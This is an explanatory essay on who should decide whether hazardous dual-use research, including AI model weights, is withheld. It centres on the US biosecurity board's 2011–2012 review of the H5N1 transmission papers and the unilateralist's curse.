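# Independent Review Bodies for Decisions to Withhold Hazardous Research

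## What can be withheld, and who can withhold it

Research teams sometimes produce something both useful and dangerous, such as a method that makes a virus spread more easily or an AI model that could guide a novice through work that used to require an expert. The team must then decide whether to publish it, restrict it or keep it. Such work is called dual-use research because its products can be used for both good and harm. Withholding means any restriction on release, including outright refusal, redaction (publishing without the hazardous details), controlled access (giving the material only to vetted applicants) and delay.

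The people who did the research usually decide whether to release or withhold it, and they may have a career or financial stake in releasing it. This possible conflict of interest is the basic argument for a review body, a group that examines a proposed release and recommends or decides what happens to it. The United States has had one for the life sciences since 2004, and its best-known case was two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011–2012. AI developers now face the same choice over their own models, datasets and findings.

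### Artifacts and findings

An artifact is a usable product of research, such as a biological sample, a dataset, code or a trained model. A finding is a result or method stated in words. A team can often publish the finding and withhold the artifact.

In 2005 a group that included US government scientists described in the journal *Science* how it had reconstructed the influenza virus of the 1918 pandemic. The virus in the laboratory was the artifact, and the article was the finding. The same week, *Nature* published the last three segments of the virus's genetic sequence. A sequence does not fit neatly into either category, because it is data from which a laboratory with the right skills may be able to build a virus.

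With AI, the artifact is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on troubleshooting and hands-on know-how in biology, and the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI could have published that score, which helps nobody make anything, and withheld the weights, which give anyone who has them the capability itself.

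Publishing findings is not always safer than releasing the artifact itself, because a competent reader can make the artifact independently if the method is described in enough detail.

### Why release is the harder choice to undo

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can roll back all the copies or make sure that every copy gets a safety update, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts this with a developer that keeps its weights and sells access, which can still cut off a customer who misuses the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that users can strip out the safeguards after release, and that later improvements can make a model more capable than it was when its developer tested it. Reviewers therefore have to judge both the model in front of them and what other people will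 turn it into.

Publishing a paper is similarly hard to reverse, since nobody can make readers forget it. A team that withholds something can still release it later. This asymmetry is the best general argument for waiting when in doubt. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system along these lines for AI models, in which developers release a model where safe access is possible and defer release where it isn't.

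The asymmetry is less clear-cut than it looks, though. The delay caused by withholding a result can't be undone, and a vaccine developer who needed the result in spring gets little from it in autumn. Withholding may also come too late. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* warned that by the time a biologist submits a paper, much of its content may already have spread through colleagues and conference talks. Even when nothing leaks, rivals can catch up. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a developer who withholds a model may delay others' access to similar capabilities by about that long.

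Whether an irreversible release is wrong depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. In OpenAI's biology test, gpt-oss did about as well as two open-weight models that anyone could already download, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, so releasing gpt-oss added little on that one measure.

### Who can stop what

The author is the first person who can withhold the work, and controls it for a while. An author can drop the experiment, destroy the sample or leave the method out of the paper, but cannot stop a rival, or a co-author who disagrees, from disclosing the same findings.

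The institution can also withhold research, because it controls the laboratory, the computers and the payroll. In the United States, institutional biosafety committees already review experiments that recombine DNA, and they can object to a project before it starts. Their power is limited, however. In *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a briefing for Congress, Shea (2007) noted that volunteers typically staff these committees, and that nobody had specified what happens if a committee opposes an experiment or its publication on security grounds and the researcher disagrees.

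Funders have the most power before the work begins, because experiments often can't be done without their money. They can also punish researchers and institutions later. The United States Government (2026) threatens violators of its July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research with immediate loss of federal grants and up to five years without new ones. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. No funder can make a result secret again once it has been published.

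A journal can refuse a paper or ask for cuts, but it controls only what appears in its own pages. Shea observed that if *Science* had rejected its article on the 1918 flu, *Nature*, a British journal, might still have published the companion paper. A website that hosts datasets, code or model weights can likewise take down its own files, but copies elsewhere remain.

A company's board can forbid the release of anything the company owns, including work that no journal or grant officer will ever see. A commercial AI developer may be the author, institution, funder and host of the same work. The checks that a university biologist meets one after another then all fall under a single chain of command, headed by a board that usually has a financial interest in the decision.

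Governments can classify information and control exports. Outside those powers, their ability to stop publication is limited, at least in the United States. In 2005 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) objected when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish an analysis of what would happen if someone put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. The journal delayed the paper, then published it. The authors weren't federal employees and the government hadn't paid for the research. Shea treated it as an open question whether the government could block publication even of work it had funded.

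The last party is the outside review body, which has no laboratory, grants or journal of its own. It can stop something only if a laboratory, funder or journal agrees to act on its advice, or if a law gives it the power to do so.

### Before the work, or before the release

Reviewers can step in before the research begins or before its results are released. Early review can prevent a dangerous artifact from ever existing, which leaves nothing to leak or steal, but the reviewers have to guess what the experiment will produce. Reviewers who step in before release know the results, but by then the sample already exists and several people know how to make another.

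The 2026 US policy relies heavily on early review. It covers gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The government bans federal funding for the kind it defines as dangerous, and sends proposals that might meet the definition to a single independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which has 90 days, where practicable, to respond. Researchers whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The policy provides for much less at the publication stage, where journal editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building biological models and software, unless the research involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

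### Advice, orders and independence

Others may reject an advisory body's recommendation, but they must follow a binding body's decision. A body's name does not reliably show which kind it is. The United States Government says the ITPRB, which agencies have until mid-October 2026 to set up, will issue a "final recommendation". The funding agency must obtain this recommendation but still makes the decision itself. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research, according to GAO, the auditor that works for Congress. A refusal from that board would therefore prevent the research from receiving federal funding.

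"Independent" is slippery too. It can mean at least three things, and a body may have one without the others.

A reviewer can be independent of the authors, with no stake in their paper and no bias against it. Most schemes provide at least this kind of independence. The 2026 policy, for example, requires each institution that proposes potentially dangerous work to set up an institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five members with no conflicts of interest in the research they review.

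Independence from the institution's money is harder to achieve. Members of such a committee may have no connection to the project but still work for the university that will lose the grant. Shea cites critics who made this complaint about local review in general, arguing that institutions have a stake in the success of their own research, so they are slower to see its dangers and err towards permitting it. Funders have the same problem. Reason (2025) reported that under earlier US policies, agencies such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided which of their own projects needed tougher scrutiny, and that the panel responsible for it saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. That record could mean the experiments were safe, but it is also what one would expect when a funder chooses which of its own decisions to question.

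Independence from government depends on who can appoint and remove the reviewers. In July 2014, NIH told nearly half the experts on the US biosecurity board in a Sunday-night email that it had approved their replacements (Begley and Morgan, 2014). NIH called this routine rotation and said the departing members' terms had been renewed several times. More recently, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That committee does not deal with dual-use research, but the health secretary also appoints the biosecurity board's members.

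### The Fink report and the founding of the NSABB

That board grew out of a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, met between April 2002 and January 2003, soon after the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters. Three published papers had caused controversy: one on a synthetic poliovirus, one on an engineered mousepox virus, and one involving the complement system, a part of the body's immune defences. No review body had existed to assess them. According to the committee, scientific officials in Australia and the editors of the *Journal of Virology* had judged the mousepox paper worth publishing.

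The committee's report, which came out in October 2003 and which everyone calls the Fink report, named seven kinds of experiment that should get a second look before anyone does them or publishes them in full. They are experiments that would:

1. make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give a microbe resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
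4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change the range of hosts it infects;
6. help it evade diagnosis or detection;
7. turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy come from the list, as the virologist Wain-Hobson pointed out in an essay welcoming the policy.

Under the National Academies committee's plan, researchers would flag such experiments on a form they already filled in for their biosafety committee. The biosafety committee would clear the project or refer it to an expanded national panel on recombinant DNA, and the hardest cases might go on to the director of NIH, who could refuse permission. But the National Academies committee wanted scientists and journals to govern publication themselves. It thought these judgements depended too much on expertise and on the particular case to be written into regulations, and it feared that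 vague rules about "sensitive" information would scare people away from biodefence research.

The committee proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense to advise everyone involved. It considered making the board fully independent, conceded that no arrangement met all the criteria, and chose to place it within HHS, which already led the government's work in biotechnology. This put the board in the same department as NIH, which funds much of the research in question.

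HHS announced the board in March 2004 as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), with "Biosecurity" replacing "Biodefense" in the earlier name. Miller reported at the time, in *New US board for biosecurity*, that the board would work through voluntary guidelines, with no penalties for ignoring them. Months after the announcement, the board still had no members, and it first met on June 30, 2005. Its charter allowed up to 25 voting members, none of them federal employees, along with nonvoting officials from the agencies that fund or conduct life sciences research.

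The board's first manuscript, the 1918 flu paper, arrived within months. The health secretary asked for the board's advice shortly before publication, after the heads of two federal health agencies had already reviewed the article and favoured publishing it. The board agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and asked only that an editorial on biosecurity run beside the article. *Science* printed both, but its editor, Donald Kennedy, was annoyed at what he called an "11th-hour intervention". He wrote that he would have published even if the board had said no, unless the government had classified the paper. The board had no way to deal with such a refusal, and didn't need one in 2005 because everyone agreed on publication, but it did need one for the H5N1 papers in late 2011.

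## How the US biosecurity board reviewed the H5N1 papers

By 2011 public health officials had worried for more than a decade about H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infects people. About 60% of the people known to have caught it had died. Most people who caught it got it from birds, and it rarely passed between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals, so two NIH-funded research teams ran experiments to find out.

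Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, sent his team's manuscript to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*. Both teams had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for humans. The viruses stayed in the two laboratories throughout the controversy, and the board had to decide what to do about the findings.

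Fouchier's virus was more alarming than Kawaoka's. Kawaoka's killed none of the ferrets, while accounts of how deadly Fouchier's was "differed somewhat", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The board was later divided because of this uncertainty about Fouchier's virus.

### How the manuscripts reached the board

When the government asked the NSABB for advice in autumn 2011, both teams had finished their experiments and submitted their papers. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference in Malta that September, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts.

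Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona judge who sat on the board, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that someone, whom she does not identify, showed the manuscripts to the White House's national security staff. The staff took their concerns to HHS, which asked the board for a recommendation. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors recognised that someone might use the results to make a weapon and asked the board for its opinion. The two accounts may describe different steps in the same process. In either case, the papers reached the board because particular people became worried. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the United States had no general policy on research that creates or enhances viruses capable of causing a pandemic.

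### The plan to publish the conclusions and remove the details

The board set up a working group on the two papers. Ehrlich recalls hundreds of hours of discussion, all held in private, partly for security and partly because the authors and journals did not want the manuscripts to become public early. NIH announced the result on December 20, 2011. The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and the safety measures they had taken. HHS agreed and passed on the advice, which NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) describes as non-binding.

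The following month, the members explained their reasoning in a *Science* article, which the National Academies reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Their recommendation had been unanimous. They judged the potential harm of publishing in full to be unusually large and greater than the benefit. They knew nobody had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before, and they worried about the precedent. But they thought the public could get most of the benefit from the result alone. If governments knew that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, they could start preparing for a natural pandemic without knowing how to make the virus.

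The board and the government both saw a gap in this reasoning, because some people did have a use for the details. A laboratory that tests samples from sick birds might want to know which genetic changes to look for, and a vaccine developer might want to know which strains to prepare against. The government therefore promised to build a mechanism to give the withheld information to people with a legitimate need for it. Without one, redaction would keep the information from health officials as well as attackers.

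The board had also discussed a voluntary moratorium on communicating this kind of research. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than thirty other flu researchers announced that they would pause the experiments themselves for 60 days. According to Epstein, the pause lasted about a year.

### Why nobody could run the access scheme

*Science* and *Nature* were prepared to redact, but only if the flu researchers and health officials who needed the full results could still get them. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) describes this condition in its account of the case. The government had started looking for a way to meet the condition in December. When the board asked about progress at the end of March, officials said they were still exploring options and had not found a way to do it.

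Part of the difficulty was practical. Somebody had to decide who counted as a legitimate user, which organisation would rule on applications, and how to deliver the material securely to laboratories in many countries. The material also had to stay confidential afterwards, when dozens of people might have read it.

Export-control laws, which restrict sending sensitive goods and information abroad, were a further obstacle. The US government would trigger them by withholding information for security reasons. CTV News reported that, as the months passed, it became clear that these laws would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. The Netherlands had its own export rules, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) lists both countries' regulations among the obstacles. The two governments could therefore allow a journal to publish the papers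 in full, but had no ready legal way to share the full papers with only selected foreign health laboratories.

There was also a diplomatic problem, because flu surveillance depends on countries sharing samples of the viruses that circulate on their territory. In 2011, after several years of difficult negotiation, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted a framework under which countries that share viruses can expect a share in the benefits of research on them. Under a US-run access scheme, American officials would have decided whether a country with H5N1 in its poultry could read about a danger to its own population. Ten days after the NSABB's announcement, WHO warned publicly that the H5N1 research must not undermine the framework.

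### The WHO meeting in Geneva

WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012. They included people involved in the research, its oversight or its possible publication, as well as representatives from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and redacted versions of the two manuscripts under tight security.

They agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers. They saw no practical way to limit access, and thought setting one up would take too long to meet public health needs. Some also doubted that redaction would hide much. Neither team had used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full disclosure on public health grounds, but wanted to delay it so that WHO could explain the research to the public and experts could review the safety conditions for further work.

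The weight the NSABB should have given this advice depends on who attended the Geneva meeting and what WHO had asked them to do. Butler reports in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that the 22 participants were mainly flu researchers. WHO had asked them for practical answers about access and storage, and had told them the meeting was not the place to debate the wider social and scientific concerns. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official in charge, said later meetings with broader attendance would address those concerns. The group was therefore well placed to judge whether redaction could work, but much less so to judge whether publication was safe.

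The vote for openness was not unanimous either. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the NSABB, did not support full publication, and neither did Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both studies. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that this was the only major point on which the group did not reach consensus. David Fidler, an international law specialist at Indiana University, told Butler that the meeting had not broken the deadlock, because the US government still disagreed. Participants had accepted a delay, hoping the government would change its mind.

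### What changed at the March meeting

HHS called the board back to a closed meeting on March 29 and 30 to assess revised versions of the two manuscripts. This time members also had clarifications from the authors, unpublished data on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in the wild, and a classified security briefing.

The most important clarification was that Fouchier's virus was not highly lethal when ferrets caught it through the air. The revised manuscript made this clear, according to slides that Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, showed research administrators that June (Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*). The virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their noses or windpipes, and the natural virus also killed them this way. Anyone who had understood the first version to describe a virus that was both deadly and easily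 spread now had reason to reconsider.

The board voted on the papers separately. It unanimously recommended that Kawaoka's revised paper be communicated in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, "but not as currently written". The vote was a reversal, but the majority still wanted several scientific clarifications. It also said that Fouchier should not add further information that would help someone build a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air.

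NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board starts from a presumption of openness. It would restrict research only if someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Board members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper met that standard.

The majority thought the papers would not immediately enable an attack, because the mutations described in them did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would, because his viruses spread between ferrets and still appeared as dangerous as the H5N1 strain they came from, which was known to be highly dangerous in humans. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had worked with less virulent strains. All 18 voting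 members therefore supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, while six opposed publishing Fouchier's.

The majority and minority also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new field data suggesting that knowledge of specific mutations might improve surveillance, help officials judge which circulating strains posed the greatest threat, and inform decisions about vaccine stockpiles. The minority answered that the virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, so surveillance teams might watch for the wrong changes. They also argued that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. The majority was itself cautious, saying that the data "may" help and that the idea needed more research.

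The majority also argued that if the United States held back information that could protect other countries, those countries might become less willing to cooperate on flu. The minority accepted that cooperation mattered but did not think it outweighed the risk.

The 12–6 vote is weaker evidence for full publication than it looks, because the board could no longer choose redaction, as it had in December. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had in effect ruled out redaction, so members had to choose between full publication and none. One member told CTV News after the meeting that the board would have preferred redaction but had concluded that it wasn't feasible. Some of the 12 may therefore have voted for full publication only because they preferred it to complete suppression, though the published tally does not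 show how many. Both sides still urged the government to build a controlled-access mechanism for future cases.

In November the board observed that the split showed how far such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On April 12 he wrote to Patterson that the meeting's agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He added that he did not suspect a sinister motive, but thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing the risks carefully. Somebody leaked the letter, and the news staffs of *Science* and *Nature* reported on it. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*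 (2012) gives the fullest summary, but it appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's centre publishes.

Osterholm complained most about which experts had spoken. To judge whether the papers were dangerous, the board had to know how easily other people could repeat the work. The experts who addressed this question did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the board's decision would affect them too. Osterholm said he had tried and failed to get senior flu researchers without that stake invited. *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (Pandemic Information News, 2012) reprints a passage in which he quoted one of them, a virologist who was undecided about the right policy but believed that outspoken colleagues were understating the added risk. The virologist argued that only a handful of laboratories could have done the work from the outline already in circulation,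 and that the full details would let many more do it.

Osterholm raised a similar objection about the benefits. The board had heard repeatedly that the data would help surveillance, but not from anyone doing frontline surveillance of H5N1 in animals. Officials at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health had told him that, without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally change what most affected countries did. He called the security briefing "one of the most incomplete and, dare I say, useless" he had attended. It had not covered the possibility that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments without adequate precautions.

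Osterholm also thought the decision had only postponed the problem. At the meeting, Fouchier had disclosed a further result that was not in the manuscript, and Osterholm said the board would surely have to review it next. Ehrlich and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, had voted with Osterholm, and both said publicly that his concerns deserved serious attention.

Patterson replied on April 25, and NIH later gave her letter to reporters who asked for it. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she denied anyone had designed the agenda to get a particular result. She said her staff had sent the draft to members on March 21 and could find no comments from Osterholm, nor any suggestions of experts to invite. Officials from the US Department of Agriculture and WHO, the latter a senior one, were there to speak about surveillance, and the board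 itself was made up of disinterested experts, she said. She added that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful, and that Osterholm had himself presented some of the views he called missing.

Osterholm says he tried to get particular people invited, while Patterson says NIH never received their names. It is unclear from the press accounts of the two letters who was right. On other points, her answers only partly address his complaint. A WHO assistant director-general can describe surveillance policy, but he does not collect samples from poultry. And a board of impartial members still needs impartial witnesses on technical questions outside most members' own work. The members included a retired judge, a retired Air Force general and a plant pathologist, as well as several microbiologists.

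Patterson was both the board's executive director and an NIH official, so the agency that had funded both studies also employed the staff who prepared the meeting. Fauci, whose institute had paid for the work, sat on the board as a non-voting member. Ehrlich later said that a funder's conflict of interest is inherent in such cases. These ties don't prove that NIH slanted the agenda, but they made it hard for NIH to show that it hadn't. If three of the 12 had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie, but nobody can say whether different speakers would have persuaded them.

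The dispute extended beyond the agenda to the board's full report, which NIH posted online the day after the press published Osterholm's letter. Several members told CTV News that they had not known NIH was about to post the report and had not had a chance to approve its final wording.

### The Dutch export licence

About three weeks after the vote, the US government accepted the board's advice. NIH's director announced that he and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, agreed both papers should be published in full because the information had clear value for pandemic preparedness (Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, 2012.

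Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. In a letter to parliament on March 7, the Dutch health minister had said that anyone who wanted to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed an export permit. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reports that the trade minister, Henk Bleker, thought the government could block publication by refusing a permit. *Science* is an American journal, so the Dutch government considered submitting the revised manuscript an export.

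Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper without applying for an export permit, because he was convinced he didn't need one. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported a ministry spokesman's reply that the NSABB's view would "carry weight" but that the Netherlands would decide for itself. If Fouchier had gone ahead, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied for the permit. The government met with scientists, journal editors and international officials on April 23, and Bleker's approval was public by April 27, when CIDRAP News published *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

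Erasmus Medical Center already had the licence, but it then went to court to challenge the principle that scientists need an export licence to publish research. On September 20, 2013, a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported the court's finding that publishing without a licence would have broken European law. The ruling implied that future Dutch studies of the same kind would also need a licence.

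Erasmus appealed, and on July 15, 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it, so the judges saw no live dispute and held that the lower court should never have taken up the case. The annulment removed a precedent unfavourable to Erasmus, but after three years of argument, the Dutch courts had not settled whether a government can require an export licence for a scientific paper.

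In a letter to parliament, the Dutch government later conceded one criticism, that Fouchier had learned of the licence requirement very late.

### Lessons for a review body

Both governments got involved late. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's experiments clearly fell within the Fink report's 2003 list. Ehrlich thinks NIH's institute should have flagged the work when the researchers designed it and required a plan for communicating unexpected results. By the time the board met, it could no longer ask for a safer experiment or be sure of keeping the details private. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the research, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. After the March vote, he called the reversal a practical decision, since the rest would probably have leaked online. "Information that's not born classified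 can't be reborn as classified," he said in Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Epstein says that if the US oversight policy released on March 29, 2012, the first day of the board's meeting, had existed earlier, it would have caught the work at the proposal stage.

The case also shows how much a reviewer depends on the people under review. The board's view of Fouchier's virus changed partly because Fouchier explained his results more clearly. He had an obvious interest in the outcome, so even if his explanation was right, someone without such an interest should check it before a vote. Outsiders could not check it because much of the evidence was confidential. Secrecy also hurt the board itself. Ehrlich describes how members could not correct inaccurate leaks, or commentary from people who had not read the manuscripts, without breaking their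 promise of confidentiality.

The lack of a workable middle option probably shaped the outcome more than anything else. In November 2012 the board said the choice was between publishing openly and severely restricting distribution, for instance by classifying the work. It had earlier recommended something in between, but the recommendation failed, whatever its merits, because no system existed to provide it. A body that wants to recommend controlled access should first find out who would run it, under what law, and how soon. Without those answers, it can choose only between publication and suppression, and it would do better to deliberate on that basis from the start.

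No single body had authority over the whole case. An American board advised an American department about a Dutch laboratory's paper, while WHO convened its own experts and reached a different conclusion. The only official who could legally have stopped Fouchier's paper was a Dutch trade minister, who had no part in the board's deliberations. *Science* and *Nature* were free to ignore the board's recommendation, but both held their papers back for months. *Science* did so even though its editor had been ready to defy the board in 2005. The journals' willingness to follow the advice depended on a promise that the government couldn't keep.

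One case can't show whether the board was right in December or in March. If nobody has misused the papers, that could be because the majority judged the danger correctly, or because nobody capable of misusing them has tried. The case also doesn't show that controlled access can't work, since nobody tried it. The case was unusual because it involved a feared virus, a divided scientific community and worldwide press coverage. A body that reviews dozens of lesser-known papers a year would face different pressures and might make mistakes that nobody notices.

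## Choosing the decider: the authors or an outside body

Fouchier and Kawaoka knew more about their viruses than anyone on the NSABB, and both wanted to publish. The case for letting outsiders overrule authors like them has three premises: authors gain from publishing; they may not know how other people could misuse the work; and several teams often hold the same result, in which case the most optimistic team decides for everyone by publishing. Any of these premises can be false while the others are true, and each calls for a different remedy.

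### What authors gain, and what they may not know

Selgelid (2009) points out in *Governance of dual-use research* that scientists have a personal interest in the decision because they need publications to advance their careers. He adds that professional scientists will probably value scientific progress over security. Both are reasons to want a judge with no stake in the paper, even when the scientists act in good faith.

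A company's commercial interests can favor either withholding an AI model or releasing it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds an economic model of the choice between releasing an AI model's weights and keeping them. A company that keeps the weights and sells access protects its subscription revenue, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Another company may release too freely because a free model attracts developers or undercuts a competitor, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Commey calls the developer's own ranking of the options "a poor proxy" for society's ranking. Reviewers of AI releases therefore have to question a company's reasons for withholding as well as its reasons for releasing.

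The evidence for the second premise, ignorance, comes mostly from scientists' own accounts. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at one leading US university for *Unmet Expectations*. The most common answer among non-faculty was that they had never, or almost never, considered the risk that someone would deliberately misuse their laboratory's materials or published information. Only 7% of participants reported any training on the risks of releasing information, while 70% reported training on laboratory accidents. Yet 93% of those asked agreed at least slightly that thinking about information risks was their responsibility. The sample was small, only 33 people were assigned the main questions on information release, and nearly all participants worked with fairly harmless organisms.

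That last detail matters because awareness seems to depend on what people work with. In a Swiss study, *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), researchers who handled dangerous agents such as influenza said they already considered biosecurity when they designed experiments. Outside those fields, participants rated awareness as low, even among biosafety officers and institute managers. The ignorance premise is therefore weakest for laboratories like Fouchier's. It is strongest where nobody expects a hazard, as with the Australian team that was trying to sterilise mice for pest control and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice.

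Even a scientist who is alert to the dangers of research may lack the information needed to judge them. The worry about the mousepox paper was that someone might make the same change to smallpox virus, so the risk depended on who could get hold of it. Selgelid observes that if anyone knows this, intelligence and security experts do, and that the information is classified. The authors could not have judged the risk even with better training, but a reviewer with a security clearance might have been able to.

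Some scientists would answer that they may make their decisions without morally appraising how others are likely to use their work, a view Douglas (2014) calls "scientific isolationism" in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. This is an odd reason for leaving release to the authors, though, because if they don't have to appraise the uses, somebody else has to.

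### The unilateralist's curse

Even if the authors have no stake in publishing and understand the risks as well as anyone, a problem remains if several of them can each release the research. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

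The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of groups to act too often when any member can act alone. Each member wants what is best for everyone, but their estimates differ, and it takes only one person who overestimates the benefit to release the result. Similarly, the winning bidder in an auction is the one who valued the item most highly, and has therefore often overpaid.

The model needs only a few symbols. Let V* be the true value of releasing the result, counting everyone's gains and losses, so that V* is negative if release does more harm than good. There are N actors. Each one sees V* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases if the total is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. When V* is negative, an actor wrongly releases if the error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability

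p = 1 − F(−V*).

All N actors correctly hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The probability that at least one wrongly releases is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Suppose a release has a true value of −1, and actors' estimates of that value have normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor wrongly releases 16% of the time. The probability that five actors all hold back is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%, so at least one of them releases 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%. This happens even though no actor is selfish or careless and their estimates are right on average.

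The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse: if release needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Suppose a release has a true value of +1, any of five reviewers can veto it, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly judging its value to be negative. The group would then block this beneficial release 58% of the time.

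| Who decides | A release worth −1 goes ahead | A release worth +1 is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One actor alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% |

A veto makes sense only if a wrongful release is far worse than a wrongful refusal. When the two mistakes are about equally bad, a majority vote is much better than letting any one person block release or letting any one person authorize it.

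Most of the reduction in wrongful releases comes from having one decision instead of five. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule under which the tallest person able to release the result decides for the whole group. Height has nothing to do with judgement, yet this rule cuts wrongful releases from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts them further, to 3%. An outside body can provide both the single decision and the majority vote, but only if everyone who holds the result accepts its decision. If one team ignores it, that team's own errors can again lead to a wrongful release.

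In principle, authors could correct for the curse without an outside body by demanding a larger expected benefit before releasing a result they suspect others also have. If most possible releases have values near zero, with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold in this model rises from zero for a lone author to 0.54 for two authors and 1 for four. But an author rarely knows how many others have the same result, and the calculation assumes they all apply the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues concede that most people couldn't do this in practice. They put more hope in shared rules and cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the risks together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

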